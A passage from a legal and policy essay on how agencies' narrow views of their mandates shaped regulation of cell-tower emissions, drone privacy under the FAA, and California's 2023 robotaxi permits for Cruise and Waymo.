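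The district court found that substantial evidence supported the aesthetic objections, but it still ordered the county to issue the permits. It did not send the case back for the board to decide again without considering emissions, because it expected the board to delete the unlawful reason and refuse again for the same underlying motive. On appeal, the county argued that Miller had spoken only for himself and that its other reasons were sufficient. The Fourth Circuit found that the whole board had adopted his reason through its vote and written decision. It accepted that the lawful reasons would have been enough by themselves, but held that they did not excuse the board for exceeding its authority.

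Judge Wynn dissented on the silo. T-Mobile needed two separate permits, and the board had cited emissions in refusing only one. It had refused the other because the county preferred antennas on existing structures and there were already silos within two miles. T-Mobile had said it could not reach a deal for those silos because the property was in foreclosure, but the foreclosure had since ended and the company had not approached the new owners. Wynn also saw no reason to assume that the county would defy a court order to reconsider. His objection is strong, because the majority gave T-Mobile a permit that the board had lawful grounds to withhold. The majority answered that the board had decided both permits in one proceeding with one vote.

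The bell tower case had the opposite outcome. Residents and one supervisor had raised health concerns there too, but the board's written decision cited only the location and the effect on neighboring homes. The Fourth Circuit upheld the refusal, even though the church could have built a bell tower of up to 74 feet, six feet shorter than T-Mobile's, for its own use without special permission. The court said the law does not stop citizens from talking about emissions but does stop the board from acting on what they say.

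The supervisors may well have disliked the bell tower for its looks alone. But a board can write the same decision whether it refuses a tower for its looks or out of fear of emissions. The clearest difference between the two cases was that the board admitted its concern about emissions in only one of them. A careful county attorney would conclude that supervisors should keep emissions out of their motions and written reasons, which is roughly what Miller said local governments were already doing.

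A court could instead ask whether the board would have refused the tower anyway. That test would protect honest boards with good reasons, but it would also let a board act on an unlawful reason whenever it could also find a lawful one. The Fourth Circuit's approach avoids this problem but discourages candor. The court tied its order to the circumstances, including the board's genuine and substantial concern about emissions, so a passing remark by one supervisor might not invalidate a county's whole decision.

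The limits also make hearings less informative. *Wireless Towers*, a 2012 handout from the agency Knox Planning, explained that local and state agencies have no authority to make siting decisions based on radiation. Residents who learn this have good reason to talk about views and property values instead. The Fourth Circuit counted property values as a valid concern, although buyers might pay less for a house near a tower because they are afraid of it. Anyone who later reads the written decisions to find out what worried the public will find much more about silos than about health.

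An agency that licenses robotaxis would have the same incentive if a statute barred it from considering delays to ambulances. If it wanted to refuse a permit because the company's cars ran red lights, its lawyers would tell it to leave ambulance delays out of the refusal letter, because mentioning them could invalidate the whole refusal.

### The agency left in charge

The FCC could still regulate emissions after towns lost that power. NEPA, the federal environmental law, required it to have guidelines on human exposure to radio waves, and it adopted its first set in 1985. In 1996 it replaced them with a combination of two expert bodies' standards. Both standards were based on the fact that strong radio waves heat the body. The public limit was one-fifth of the limit for workers, partly to protect people in poor health.

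The FCC has expertise in radio rather than medicine. In the Cellular Phone Taskforce case, opponents said it had neglected evidence of harm from radiation too weak to heat tissue. The FCC replied that it could not practicably evaluate such studies itself and that it relied on health agencies and standards bodies. The Second Circuit found this reasonable because those organizations knew of the evidence and were satisfied with the limits. The court also expected them to follow new research, so the FCC could learn from them if its limits became outdated.

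That arrangement works only if the other organizations keep doing their part. Environmental Health Trust, a group that campaigns for stricter limits, says that EPA lost its funding for this work in 1996, just as it was about to recommend its own safety limits. But according to the Department of Justice's Santa Fe brief, EPA's administrator wrote to the FCC in July 1996 that the FCC's new limits addressed EPA's concerns about protecting public health.

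According to Law Street Media's *D.C. Circuit Remands Radiofrequency Radiation Order to FCC*, the FCC opened an inquiry into its radiofrequency exposure limits in March 2013, citing the spread of wireless devices and new research since 1996. It closed the inquiry in December 2019 without changing the limits, and Environmental Health Trust and others sued.

In *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC had acted arbitrarily by not responding to evidence that radiation below its limits may cause harms other than cancer. The court ordered the agency to address long-term exposure, the effects on children and the environment, and changes in people's use of wireless technology since 1996. The FCC also had to explain why it had kept its procedures for testing phones. It had relied on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the majority thought the FDA's brief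 conclusions did not explain enough. Bloomberg Law's *FCC Ordered to Explain Cell Phone Radiation Guidelines* (2021) reported that Judge Henderson, dissenting in part, thought the FCC had reasonably relied on them.

The court took "no position in the scientific debate", so it did not find that phones or towers make people ill. It accepted the FCC's explanation on cancer and left the limits in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Divided D.C. Circuit Remands FCC Retention of 1996 RF Limits* (2021) suggested that the FCC could supply the missing reasoning fairly easily, because its lawyers had already offered much of it during the appeal.

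Five years later, the FCC had still not done so. On September 17, 2026, it asked for public comments, due October 22, on the issues that the court had sent back. The same day, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) opened a broader inquiry into the health effects of electromagnetic fields. ARRL's *FCC and HHS Initiate New Proceedings on RF Exposure* (2026), written for amateur radio operators, states that neither inquiry changes the current rules, though either could lead to changes.

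The health agencies may be less help to the FCC this time. HHS announced a study of cellphone radiation in January 2026, and the FDA, which is part of HHS, took down web pages with what a spokesman called "old conclusions" on the subject, according to Powers Health's *HHS announces new study of cellphone radiation and health* (2026). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who heads HHS, was one of the lawyers on the briefs against the FCC in 2021, so the FCC depends for medical advice on a department led by a former opponent in the same dispute. Kennedy may be right to want more research, but the wireless industry has some reason to doubt his impartiality.

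Meanwhile, the FCC has been making towers easier to build. On September 30, 2026, it voted to revise its NEPA reviews for communications towers (Stine, 2026, *FCC Eases Environmental Policy for Communications Towers*). Law360's *FCC Eases Federal Enviro Reviews Of Broadband Projects* described the change as a substantial cut.

The FCC opened its inquiry more than thirteen years ago and has made no binding change to the limits since. Congress acted much faster on the warm water at Vermont Yankee. The comparison is a little unfair, because the effect of warm water on fish was much better established than any effect of a cell tower on its neighbors. But since 2021 the FCC has mostly had to explain itself, which it could have done whether or not the limits needed to change.

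### What the evidence shows

Strong radio waves are known to heat tissue, but they do not damage cells the way X-rays can. The dispute is about whether long exposure at lower levels causes harm in some other way.

The evidence on cancer is fairly reassuring. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no connection between cellphone use and brain cancer, according to a USA Today article in the files of the Town of Yorktown, New York. In Compliance Magazine's *U.S. HHS to Investigate Cellphone Radiation* reports that Elizabeth Platz, a cancer epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins, said the same of large population studies. A federal study that critics often cite found tumors in male rats after heavy exposure, but John Bucher, a senior scientist on the study, said the rats' exposure was stronger and longer than people's, according to the radio station WCCS.

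Most of this research concerns phones, which people hold against their heads. A tower exposes almost everyone who lives near it to much weaker radio waves than a phone does, so if phones are safe, towers very probably are too. The evidence on other effects, such as those on children's development, is less settled, and this was the part of the record that the FCC had failed to answer. *U.S. Policy on Wireless Technologies and Health* (2025) calls the American rules outdated and poorly enforced. The rules are old, but that does not show that they are unsafe, since the threshold at which radio waves heat a person has not changed since 1996.

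### The case for one national standard

The evidence supports Congress's decision to keep town boards from judging the health effects of cell towers. Whether a given dose of radio waves is harmful does not depend on the county. Few counties employ anyone who can evaluate the studies, and supervisors must face frightened voters at the next election. If supervisors could refuse towers over emissions, many would probably do so on weak evidence.

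Refusing the tower would also affect people who never came to the hearing. T-Mobile already had 56 facilities in Loudoun County, and their coverage needed to overlap. Its expert estimated that the gap around the bell tower site covered about 1.4 square miles and left 10,536 residents without reliable indoor service. The county's expert found fewer gaps, but a neighborhood that rejects a tower can still weaken service for drivers, visitors and people calling an ambulance. The International Telecommunication Union's *Question 7/2* describes the policymaker's task as protecting the public without needlessly restrictive rules that hurt service. A national body can weigh those interests together, while a town board hears mostly from the tower's neighbors.

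The compromise Congress chose leaves towns in charge of matters they know well, such as whether a tower disguised as a silo suits the landscape. If Congress had instead set a minimum federal standard and let towns be stricter, a town could have effectively banned towers by setting a strict enough limit, and companies would have had to redesign their networks every time a town changed its limit.

These are good arguments for a single standard, and they would apply equally to one that the FCC reviewed regularly. Clause (iv) gives the FCC no deadline for reviewing its limits and does not suspend the bar when a court finds the agency's reasoning inadequate. After the 2021 ruling, towns still had to treat the 1996 limits as conclusive, even though the FCC had not adequately explained why it kept them. Congress could fix this without returning health decisions to towns, for example by requiring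 a review every ten years.

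## Drones and the federal agency that declined to regulate privacy

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drone flights in American airspace, but its rules do not limit what a drone may film. The FAA left privacy out of those rules because it took a narrow view of its job. No statute bars it from considering privacy in the way that the Telecommunications Act bars towns from considering radio emissions. Privacy advocates twice challenged the FAA's view in court, and both cases ended without the judges deciding whether that view was correct.

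### A petition and two lawsuits

In February 2012, Congress told the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, to work out how civilian drones could safely share the national airspace with other aircraft. On March 8, more than 100 organizations, experts and advocates joined the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, in petitioning the FAA for rules on drones and privacy. They pointed out that a drone can carry infrared cameras, license plate readers and facial recognition technology, and follow people without their noticing. According to EPIC, they also wanted the FAA to consider how operators use and keep their recordings, and whether a person should be able to get a restraining order against a drone.

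The FAA took more than two and a half years to reply. In November 2014, it wrote to EPIC that the issue was not an immediate safety concern, but promised to consider EPIC's arguments while writing a rule on small drones. When the FAA proposed that rule in February 2015, it said privacy was beyond the rule's scope.

EPIC sued the following month and lost. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2016 that EPIC was too late to challenge the rejection of its petition, because the law allows 60 days and EPIC had waited about four months after the letter. The court also ruled that EPIC was too early to challenge the rule, which was not yet final. The result was harsh for EPIC, which had been told that its arguments would be considered in the rulemaking.

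The final rule, Part 107, came out in June 2016. It covers small drones flown for purposes other than recreation. As first issued, it required the operator to keep the drone in sight, fly it only in daylight or twilight, and obey limits on speed and altitude. EPIC sued again in August.

### The FAA's reasons

In the final rule, the FAA defended its decision not to regulate privacy, and the D.C. Circuit summarized that defense in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. FAA* (2018). The agency said it had never regulated cameras unrelated to an aircraft's safe operation. It argued that none of the drone provisions in the 2012 act directed it to consider privacy, and that reading such a duty into the act would take it far beyond its long-standing authority "as a safety agency". It also said it had no power to make rules about privacy between third parties, such as a drone operator and their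 neighbors.

The FAA claimed both that Congress had not told it to consider privacy and that it had no power to regulate privacy, and it never had to choose between the two claims. If only the first is true, the FAA may still be free to consider privacy and could change its mind after enough complaints. If the second is true, only Congress can change the position.

EPIC's best argument was that a drone with a camera could be a "hazard" to the public without hitting anyone. The 2012 act required the agency to determine which drones could fly without creating a hazard to other users of the airspace or to the public. But the agency had to judge this based on factors such as a drone's size, weight, speed and proximity to airports and populated areas. Those factors help predict a crash, but most reveal little about what a drone will record.

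The Supreme Court read "public interest" in light of the statute's purposes when it refused to make the Federal Power Commission police job discrimination. A court that read "hazard" the same way would probably have agreed with the FAA that the act did not require privacy rules, though it is less clear that the act forbade them.

### Why the court never ruled

The D.C. Circuit dismissed EPIC's second case in June 2018 for lack of standing. EPIC had submitted statements from two members of its advisory board, one in Florida and one in the Boston area. Both described drone tests in their regions and feared that drones would watch them as they moved around.

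Much of the two members' evidence concerned delivery drones, which Part 107 mostly did not authorize because it excluded air carriers. The companies testing them might have been flying under separate waivers, so striking down the rule would not have stopped those flights. For the members' other fears to come true, the rule would have to bring more drones to Boston or Tampa, and those drones would have to carry cameras, record what they saw, and invade one of the two members' privacy by doing so. The D.C. Circuit found this series of events too speculative.

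EPIC also claimed that the FAA had injured it as an organization. Although the court had reminded it to submit evidence, EPIC offered no affidavit, only assertions in its brief and a reference to its website's About page. A better-prepared case might have gone further. A homeowner whose garden a surveying company filmed every week under Part 107, for instance, could have described a more concrete injury.

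Such a homeowner would have been hard to find in time, however. The 60-day limit applies to FAA rules as well as letters, with an exception for reasonable delay, and a new rule will rarely harm anyone's privacy that quickly. Someone filmed by a drone two years later can petition for a new rule and sue if the FAA refuses, but would have to persuade a court that the FAA, and not just the drone's owner, was responsible for the injury.

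The FAA's view of its mandate therefore still stands, though no court has endorsed it. If the judges had reached the question in 2018, they might well have deferred to the FAA under the Chevron doctrine, but a court that reached it today would have to decide for itself what the statute means.

### The hobbyist who won

A year before it dismissed EPIC's case, the same court readily ruled on an explicit limit to the FAA's power. Under the 2012 act, the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" flown as a hobby. In December 2015, the FAA nevertheless ordered hobbyists to register, pay five dollars and mark their drones with an identification number. One hobbyist, John Taylor, sued.

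The FAA argued that an older law already required the owners of all aircraft to register, and that it had merely stopped making an exception for models. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument and struck down the registration rule for hobbyists. Judge Kavanaugh wrote, "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler." He accepted that registration might help safety but said the court had to follow the statute, which Congress was free to amend.

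Taylor clearly had standing because the FAA's rule required him to pay a fee and label his own drones. He did not need to predict what other people's drones would do. As the D.C. Circuit noted in EPIC's case, standing is usually much harder to establish for people whom a regulation does not directly govern. People who want more regulation are therefore less likely to get a ruling on an agency's mandate.

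Congress restored the registration rule in December 2017, less than seven months after the court struck it down, through a paragraph in the annual defense act. It repealed the ban itself in October 2018. Congress probably acted quickly largely because the problem was clear. The FAA wanted the power, a court had identified the exact words that blocked it, and the fix was short. There was no similar court ruling on privacy for Congress to respond to.

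In the October 2018 act, Congress declared a policy that drone flights should respect personal privacy. It also made it an unfair and deceptive practice for a business to violate its own drone privacy policy, which the Federal Trade Commission can act against. However, the act did not require businesses to have a privacy policy, so a company can avoid this risk by not adopting one. More than fourteen years after EPIC's petition, the FAA still has no rule on what a drone may record.

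### What states and cities can still do

States have been more active, and at least 44 have passed drone laws since 2013, including on privacy, according to the FAA's *UAS Fact Sheet 2023* (2023). The FAA wants state and local restrictions to be consistent with federal control of the airspace, aviation safety and aircraft noise at its source. A city can therefore probably punish someone for filming through a bedroom window with a drone, but it would have trouble setting its own noise limit for drones.

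A city has a weaker legal case when it protects privacy by keeping drones away. Newton, a suburb of Boston, tried this in December 2016 with an ordinance that required owners to register their drones with the city and operators to keep them in sight. The ordinance also banned flights below 400 feet over private land without the landowner's permission, and flights at any height over city property without the city's permission. Michael Singer, a Newton doctor with an FAA drone certificate, challenged these four provisions.

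In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a federal district court held that all four challenged provisions of the city's drone ordinance conflicted with federal law. Newton required drone owners to register with the city, but the FAA intended its own registration system to be the only one. Federal rules generally kept small drones below 400 feet, so Newton's two permission requirements together left almost nowhere in the city to fly without consent, which would have defeated Congress's aim of bringing drones into the national airspace. Newton's line-of-sight rule resembled the FAA's but did not allow for the waivers the FAA could grant.

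The ruling still left cities some power to regulate drones. The judge rejected Singer's argument that federal law left no room for local regulation, because the FAA had recognized a role for it. He also said Newton could redraft its ordinance. Singer had not challenged the ordinance's restrictions on surveillance, which remained in force. Newton's mistake was to require permission for almost every flight, including flights by drones that recorded nobody.

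A narrower restriction on where drones may fly is more likely to survive a preemption challenge. In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2023), the Fifth Circuit held that federal law did not preempt a Texas ban on low drone flights over sites such as prisons and refineries. It also upheld the state's limits on drone surveillance against a free-speech challenge. DroneXL (2026) reported that 25 states had their own drone laws for critical infrastructure by 2026, and described a campaign to have the FAA preempt them. The campaign's proposed text would still leave trespass, privacy, land use and nuisance to the states.

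Trespass law is of limited help because it is unclear exactly how high a landowner's rights extend. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), a case about low military flights that had ruined a chicken farm, the Supreme Court held that a landowner owns at least as much of the airspace above the land as he can occupy or use, but it did not set a height. A drone that hovers just above a patio every evening is very likely trespassing, but one that crosses a garden once at 200 feet might not be.

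EPIC's *APA Comments* (2025), its submission on the FAA's next major drone rule, argued that neither federal nor state privacy law could serve as a backstop against drone surveillance. That seems too pessimistic, given the state statutes aimed at drones. But EPIC is right that general consumer privacy laws, which about 20 states have passed, fit drones badly, because they rely on notice and consent, and a person under a drone usually gets no notice and has no way to refuse.

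### Flights beyond the operator's sight

The next rule, Part 108, would let companies routinely fly drones that their operators cannot see, which now requires a waiver. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (August 2025) proposed replacing the waivers with standard approvals for uses such as package delivery, farming and aerial surveying. The rule would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds, including their loads, flying no higher than 400 feet, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025). The final rule was due on December 7, 2026. On December 3, it was still under a White House review that had begun in July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

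Part 108 would make automated flight the normal way to operate. Employees called flight coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of steering the drone. According to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), many companies objected that this would remove a safety backstop, because no skilled pilot could take over. Separate automated services, which the FAA would certify, would keep drones out of each other's way. Manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards that the FAA accepts and declare that the drones comply, instead of obtaining traditional airworthiness certificates.

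The proposal covers physical dangers in detail. A law Congress passed after the 2012 act directs the FAA to consider a drone's size, weight and speed, its closeness to airports and populated areas, and whether it flies over people or at night. The FAA chose population density as its main measure of risk on the ground. DLA Piper found that drone companies criticized this choice because it gave them little credit for fences or parachutes. The measure covers the risk of a drone falling on people but not what it might record about them.

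The FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) for the proposal covers the personal information the FAA would collect from manufacturers and operators. Its list of what an operator must submit includes manuals, the area of operation and a plan for keeping records, and larger operators must add a ground risk assessment. Nothing on the list concerns cameras or the people they film. The last item is any other information the FAA decides it needs to evaluate the application, so officials could ask about cameras if they came to see privacy as part of their job.

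EPIC asked the FAA to require a privacy assessment from every operator, covering what the drone's sensors can do, what data they collect and who receives it. It also wanted operators to collect only the data a flight requires. A delivery drone, for instance, could use its camera to find the doorstep without keeping the video. The FAA could require the assessment without deciding how much filming is too much, which would address part of its concern about becoming a privacy regulator. But if it made the assessment a condition of a permit, a company could sue and finally force a court to decide whether the FAA has any power over privacy.

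Noise gets much more attention than privacy. Manufacturers would have to show that their drones meet noise standards, and the FAA's environmental review modeled the noise of an average of 1,150 deliveries from a single hub. *US states challenge FAA environmental review of commercial drone package rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that 15 states and a Texas county sued in September 2026 over that review, which they consider inadequate. Privacy would be hard to add to their case because the Supreme Court held after Three Mile Island that the duty to study environmental effects covers only harms closely tied to a change in the physical environment, which probably excludes being filmed.

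According to EPIC, the proposal gives local communities no way to influence flights over their streets and homes. EPIC urged the FAA to let communities restrict or ban drones, arguing that airliners need one set of rules nationwide but that a town's drone ban has little effect on other towns. This argument is reasonable for short flights but weaker for delivery routes that cross several towns. Still, a single national standard is harder to justify for drones than for radio emissions, because communities may differ a lot in how much they mind cameras overhead.

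Some cities are testing the limits of their authority over drones. In August 2026, Wheat Ridge, Colorado, was considering a ban on drones over most public spaces, though the FAA might block it, according to TechSpot's *Drones could be banned over most public spaces in this Colorado city* (2026). *For Drone Deliveries in Flight, Local Policy in the US Lives on the Ground* (Kaye, 2026) reports that Westborough, Massachusetts, and North Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, have instead moved to restrict or prohibit delivery drone sites on the ground. In Portland, Oregon, Amazon suspended plans for a launch site after the city council took up a possible moratorium.

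Land use is a traditional local power, so these measures are probably safer in court than Newton's ordinance was, but they protect privacy only indirectly. A town can keep a launch site off its land, but drones launched from the next town can still fly over it with their cameras on.

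## California robotaxis: the 2023 permits and the court challenge

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city had objected that driverless cars kept stopping in traffic and obstructing fire crews. The CPUC agreed that this was hazardous, but it set no limits of its own on hours, area or number of cars because its permit criteria concerned passenger safety. It had taken a narrow view of its job, as the FAA had with drones and privacy. Unlike EPIC, San Francisco got a court to rule on that view, but the court ruled against the city.

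### Two permits and a traffic ticket

A robotaxi company in California needs two state permits, the first from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). *Track 1A Decision* (Commissioner Baker, 2026), a proposed ruling of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), traces the DMV's role to 2014, when the legislature put it in charge of automated vehicles on the state's roads. To get the DMV permit, a company must have tested its cars, be satisfied that they are safe, and show the DMV that its technology can respond to road situations in compliance with traffic law. The DMV then approves an operational design domain, meaning the places, hours, speeds and conditions in which the cars may drive. It can suspend the permit if it finds the cars unsafe.

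The second permit comes from the CPUC, which regulates utilities and companies that carry passengers for hire. It treats robotaxi companies as charter-party carriers, the category that covers limousines, and requires them to have the DMV's permit first.

Cities do not issue robotaxi permits. They can enforce the vehicle code and their own ordinances, but San Francisco complained in 2023 that it lacked the tools to enforce them against driverless cars. Even Cruise, which wanted the CPUC to leave traffic enforcement to the city, mentioned only the city's power to cite Cruise cars for non-moving violations, such as illegal parking.

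### The criteria of 2020

The CPUC set its criteria in its 2020 *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (the Deployment Decision). Since 2018, it had allowed companies to give free rides under two pilot programs. The companies had reported more than 600,000 automated miles, all with a test operator in the car. The CPUC had not yet issued any permits for the driverless pilot, so it set the criteria for driverless service before anyone had tried that service under its supervision.

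The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's buses and light rail, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) proposed safety goals for robotaxis. Their "Street Safety" goal was for robotaxis to improve safety for all road users, and they wanted a committee of experts to judge whether each company's cars drove more safely than a typical human. They also proposed a goal for passengers' personal safety, which each company would address in a Passenger Safety Plan.

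The CPUC rejected the first goal because the DMV already handled vehicle safety. It adopted the plan and a version of the second goal. Cruise had suggested a similar plan for shared rides, but the test that San Francisco later opposed was largely one half of the city's own proposal.

A Passenger Safety Plan must explain how the company will protect passengers in driverless cars, prevent assaults in shared rides, help customers find the right car, answer their calls and handle their complaints. These measures must also work for passengers with disabilities. The plan must describe how the company will respond to unsafe situations inside or outside the car, but the CPUC's example was hostile people, and no requirement directly addresses a car blocking a fire engine.

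The CPUC also declined to adopt goals on congestion, traffic or public transit, because these require detailed knowledge of a particular city. Several parties had asked it to give local governments the data and enforcement powers to make city traffic policy, but none had asked it to make that policy itself. Los Angeles and San Francisco also wanted to require companies to get a city's approval before charging for rides there. The CPUC promised data but refused to give cities what it called a "veto power", which it thought would lead to conflicting local rules. Streetsblog California (2020) noted this refusal and the CPUC's deference to the DMV on safety.

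Airports had more control over robotaxis than cities did, because an existing rule for charter-party carriers bars robotaxis from serving an airport without its permission. San Francisco's airport had also asked whether the cars could interpret the hand signals of people directing traffic. The CPUC called the concern serious and said the DMV should address it. Police officers in Austin later tried to direct robotaxis with such signals.

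There was a case for setting few requirements so early. The companies pointed out that nobody knew how robotaxis would perform at scale, and the CPUC planned to consider firmer targets once the industry had matured. The Sierra Club warned that by then companies and their allies would fight to keep the existing rules. In December 2020, SFMTA and SFCTA asked the CPUC to reconsider, and it refused in its *Order Modifying Certain Holdings of Decision 20-11-046 and Denying Rehearing*.

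### What Cruise had to show

By late 2022, Cruise could charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On December 16, it asked to operate in the whole city at all hours, at up to 35 miles per hour. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) records how the agency handled the request.

Cruise filed a revised Passenger Safety Plan with an advice letter, a short form of application that the CPUC adapted from its general procedures. Cruise also needed the DMV's approval for its new operational design domain. CPUC staff then checked whether the plan covered every required item and whether its methods were a reasonable way to protect passengers in the larger service. Staff can approve some advice letters themselves, but they sent Cruise's to the commissioners because it raised policy concerns.

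The CPUC accepted the plan, which described how Cruise would pick up passengers, operate around trains and respond to unplanned stops, and included a feature that let passengers share their trip with family or friends. The CPUC also noted that Cruise had reported only five collisions under its driverless permit since June 2022, none with injuries. But approval did not depend on a good driving record. In its Deployment Decision, the CPUC had set no criteria for performance on the road, which in practice left it with something close to a closed list of permit criteria. A company with the DMV's approval and a sound plan could expect to get its permit.

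### Ninety-two stops

SFMTA, SFCTA and the Mayor's Office of Disability protested. They said that 911 callers had reported 92 separate unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of which were Cruise's, between May 29 and December 31, 2022. Many of the stops were on busy downtown streets or transit routes, and some delayed buses and light rail. Cruise cars also blocked a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, ran over a fire hose and drove into an emergency scene.

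The figure of 92 is limited evidence because it leaves out stops that nobody called 911 about and does not show how often human drivers block the same streets. Still, it was a specific record of a recurring failure, and the city's requests were moderate. The city asked the CPUC to keep robotaxis out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours for the time being, let fleets grow in steps, and publish performance data for 30 days before each expansion.

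CPUC staff decided that these were not proper grounds for a protest. Under the agency's rules, a protest may not reopen an earlier order or rest purely on policy objections. The city was asking for performance standards that the CPUC had declined to set in 2020. A proper protest had to find fault with Cruise's application under the existing requirements, but the city mainly complained about what the cars did in the street.

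The CPUC treated the city's protest as an ordinary comment but still responded to it. Cruise had already responded, arguing that the DMV was responsible for the technical performance of its cars, that the city was responsible for traffic violations, and that effects on transit were outside the CPUC's jurisdiction. Each of these claims had some basis. But if the CPUC accepted all three, it would have nothing left to decide about a car that stopped in front of a fire engine.

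### Concern without conditions

The CPUC called the city's reports concerning and wrote that "public safety is passenger safety and vice versa". It formally found that unplanned stops and improper interactions with first responders create hazards for passengers and the public. It also suggested that minor incidents and near misses might be important early signs of worse incidents.

The CPUC then refused to act on the city's concerns in this decision. It said that because the DMV had approved a domain covering all of San Francisco at all times, it would not change that domain or limit the size of Cruise's fleet. It told Cruise that it expected the company to operate thoughtfully and work with emergency responders. The Los Angeles Times (2023) noted that the CPUC mentioned no concrete plans for addressing the city's concerns. The day after the vote, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in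 the North Beach neighborhood, according to Mission Local's *Cruise autonomous vehicles malfunction and clog up North Beach*. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits that October.

The CPUC's reasoning was weakest in its refusal to limit the fleet. An operational design domain does not cover how many cars a company may run. Even if the DMV was right that a Cruise car drives safely on a given street, the city could be right that several hundred of them would block too many streets. If each car stalls as often as before, doubling the fleet doubles the number of stalled cars.

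The CPUC also reasoned that the city's reports were anecdotes and not robust enough to change its findings. But its rules did not require companies to report unplanned stops, which was one of the city's complaints. As with NHTSA's crash reports, the city had to collect the missing evidence itself. The CPUC acknowledged that its data might be insufficient and had begun work on new reporting rules. It could have limited the expansion until those rules were in place, as San Francisco suggested.

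Companies also kept much of the existing data from the public by claiming confidentiality, sometimes with help from regulators. When someone requested Waymo's crash data from the DMV in 2021, the agency invited the company to seek a court order against releasing the full reports, according to the Los Angeles Times.

San Francisco's crash statistics were less persuasive than its record of stops. The city argued that Cruise's cars seemed to have a much higher rate of injury collisions than human drivers. It extrapolated a rate per 100 million miles from an estimated 790,000 miles of driving, then compared that rate with a national average that covered rural roads as well as city streets. The analysis appeared to rest on four collisions. A safety driver was in the Cruise car in three of them, and the CPUC said that in three, another vehicle had struck the Cruise car from behind. One more or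 one fewer collision would have changed the rate by a quarter.

The CPUC's claim that none of the reported incidents had caused bodily harm is also questionable. An appendix to the same resolution describes a June 2022 collision between a driverless Cruise car and a speeding Toyota, after which people from both vehicles received treatment for allegedly minor injuries. The agency may have been counting only collisions under its own permit.

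### A broader statute than the test

The CPUC's narrow test did not come from the legislature. The stated purpose of the Passenger Charter-party Carriers Act is "to promote carrier and public safety", and the act lets the CPUC do whatever is "necessary and convenient" to supervise carriers. The CPUC cited both provisions in the Cruise resolution, described its safety mandate as broad, and noted that it could modify, suspend or revoke any authorization it had granted. Nothing in those provisions prevented it from keeping Cruise out of downtown at rush hour.

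The CPUC imposed this limit on itself in the Deployment Decision, though the legislature's division of responsibility gave it a reason to. Unlike a town board considering a cell tower, the CPUC could change its own criteria. It told San Francisco to seek that change in the CPUC's general rulemaking, where it would apply to every company, and said any new requirements would bind companies that already had permits. That is a fair way to make policy, but it left the 2020 test in force while robotaxi companies expanded.

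The Calvert Cliffs ruling stopped the Atomic Energy Commission from relying on other agencies in a similar way, but under a law that required the commission itself to weigh the harm. The California statute makes public safety a purpose of regulation, but the passages the CPUC cited do not require the agency to weigh safety separately in every permit.

San Francisco also argued that state law required an environmental review before the CPUC approved so large a service. The CPUC had ruled in 2021 that the effects of these programs were too speculative to study, and it now replied that the expansion would help produce the data such a review would need. This is partly reasonable, since nobody can measure a service's effects before the service exists. However, it meant that the permit had to come before any study that might have given grounds to refuse it.

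### The case for relying on the DMV

The CPUC had good reasons to leave driving safety to the DMV. The DMV had written the rules needed for the safe operation of automated vehicles, as the legislature had told it to. It also reviewed the companies' testing, while the CPUC's experience with passenger carriers was in areas like insurance, driver training and vehicle inspections. A second review by a less expert agency might have added delay without adding much safety. It could also have produced conflicting demands, if one agency wanted a car to stop when uncertain and the other wanted it to keep moving.

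As a further safeguard, the CPUC's authorization is automatically suspended if the DMV suspends or revokes a company's permit. The CPUC could therefore rely on the DMV's continuing supervision as well as its initial approval. Traffic law requires drivers to give way to emergency vehicles, so a car that blocks a fire engine falls at least partly under the DMV's authority.

Delay would also have had drawbacks. Thirty-nine groups and individuals wrote in support of Cruise's application, including the National Federation of the Blind and other advocates for people with disabilities. For someone who cannot drive, a limit on the service's hours or area could mean having no ride.

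These arguments are stronger on engineering questions, such as whether a car can recognize a siren, than on questions about the service, such as how many cars a company should run near a fire station at rush hour. The CPUC licenses the service, and a city's transportation agency probably knows more about service questions than the DMV does. Among other things, a company must show the DMV that it is satisfied with its own tests, so in deferring to the DMV, the CPUC was also relying to some extent on the companies' judgment.

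### The challenge to Waymo's permit

San Francisco went to court over Waymo's permit, which the CPUC had approved in *Resolution TL-19144* on the same day as Cruise's. Waymo had applied for its first permit to charge for driverless rides, in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. In its protest, SFMTA pointed out that the request covered more than 95% of the city's road miles and that Waymo alone would decide how fast to expand in the city. In comments on the draft resolution, SFMTA (2023) objected that the permit would not limit the size of Waymo's fleet.

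San Francisco first asked the CPUC to reconsider, counting more than 50 occasions by August 7, 2023, on which driverless cars had impeded first responders. It then went to the California Court of Appeal, where it argued in November 2024 that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*).

The court ruled for the CPUC in January 2025, in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* describes a very deferential standard of review. The CPUC was created by the state constitution, its findings carry a strong presumption of correctness, and the court would reverse only if "no reasonable person" could have reached its conclusions. To win, San Francisco had to do much more than show that its own policy was better.

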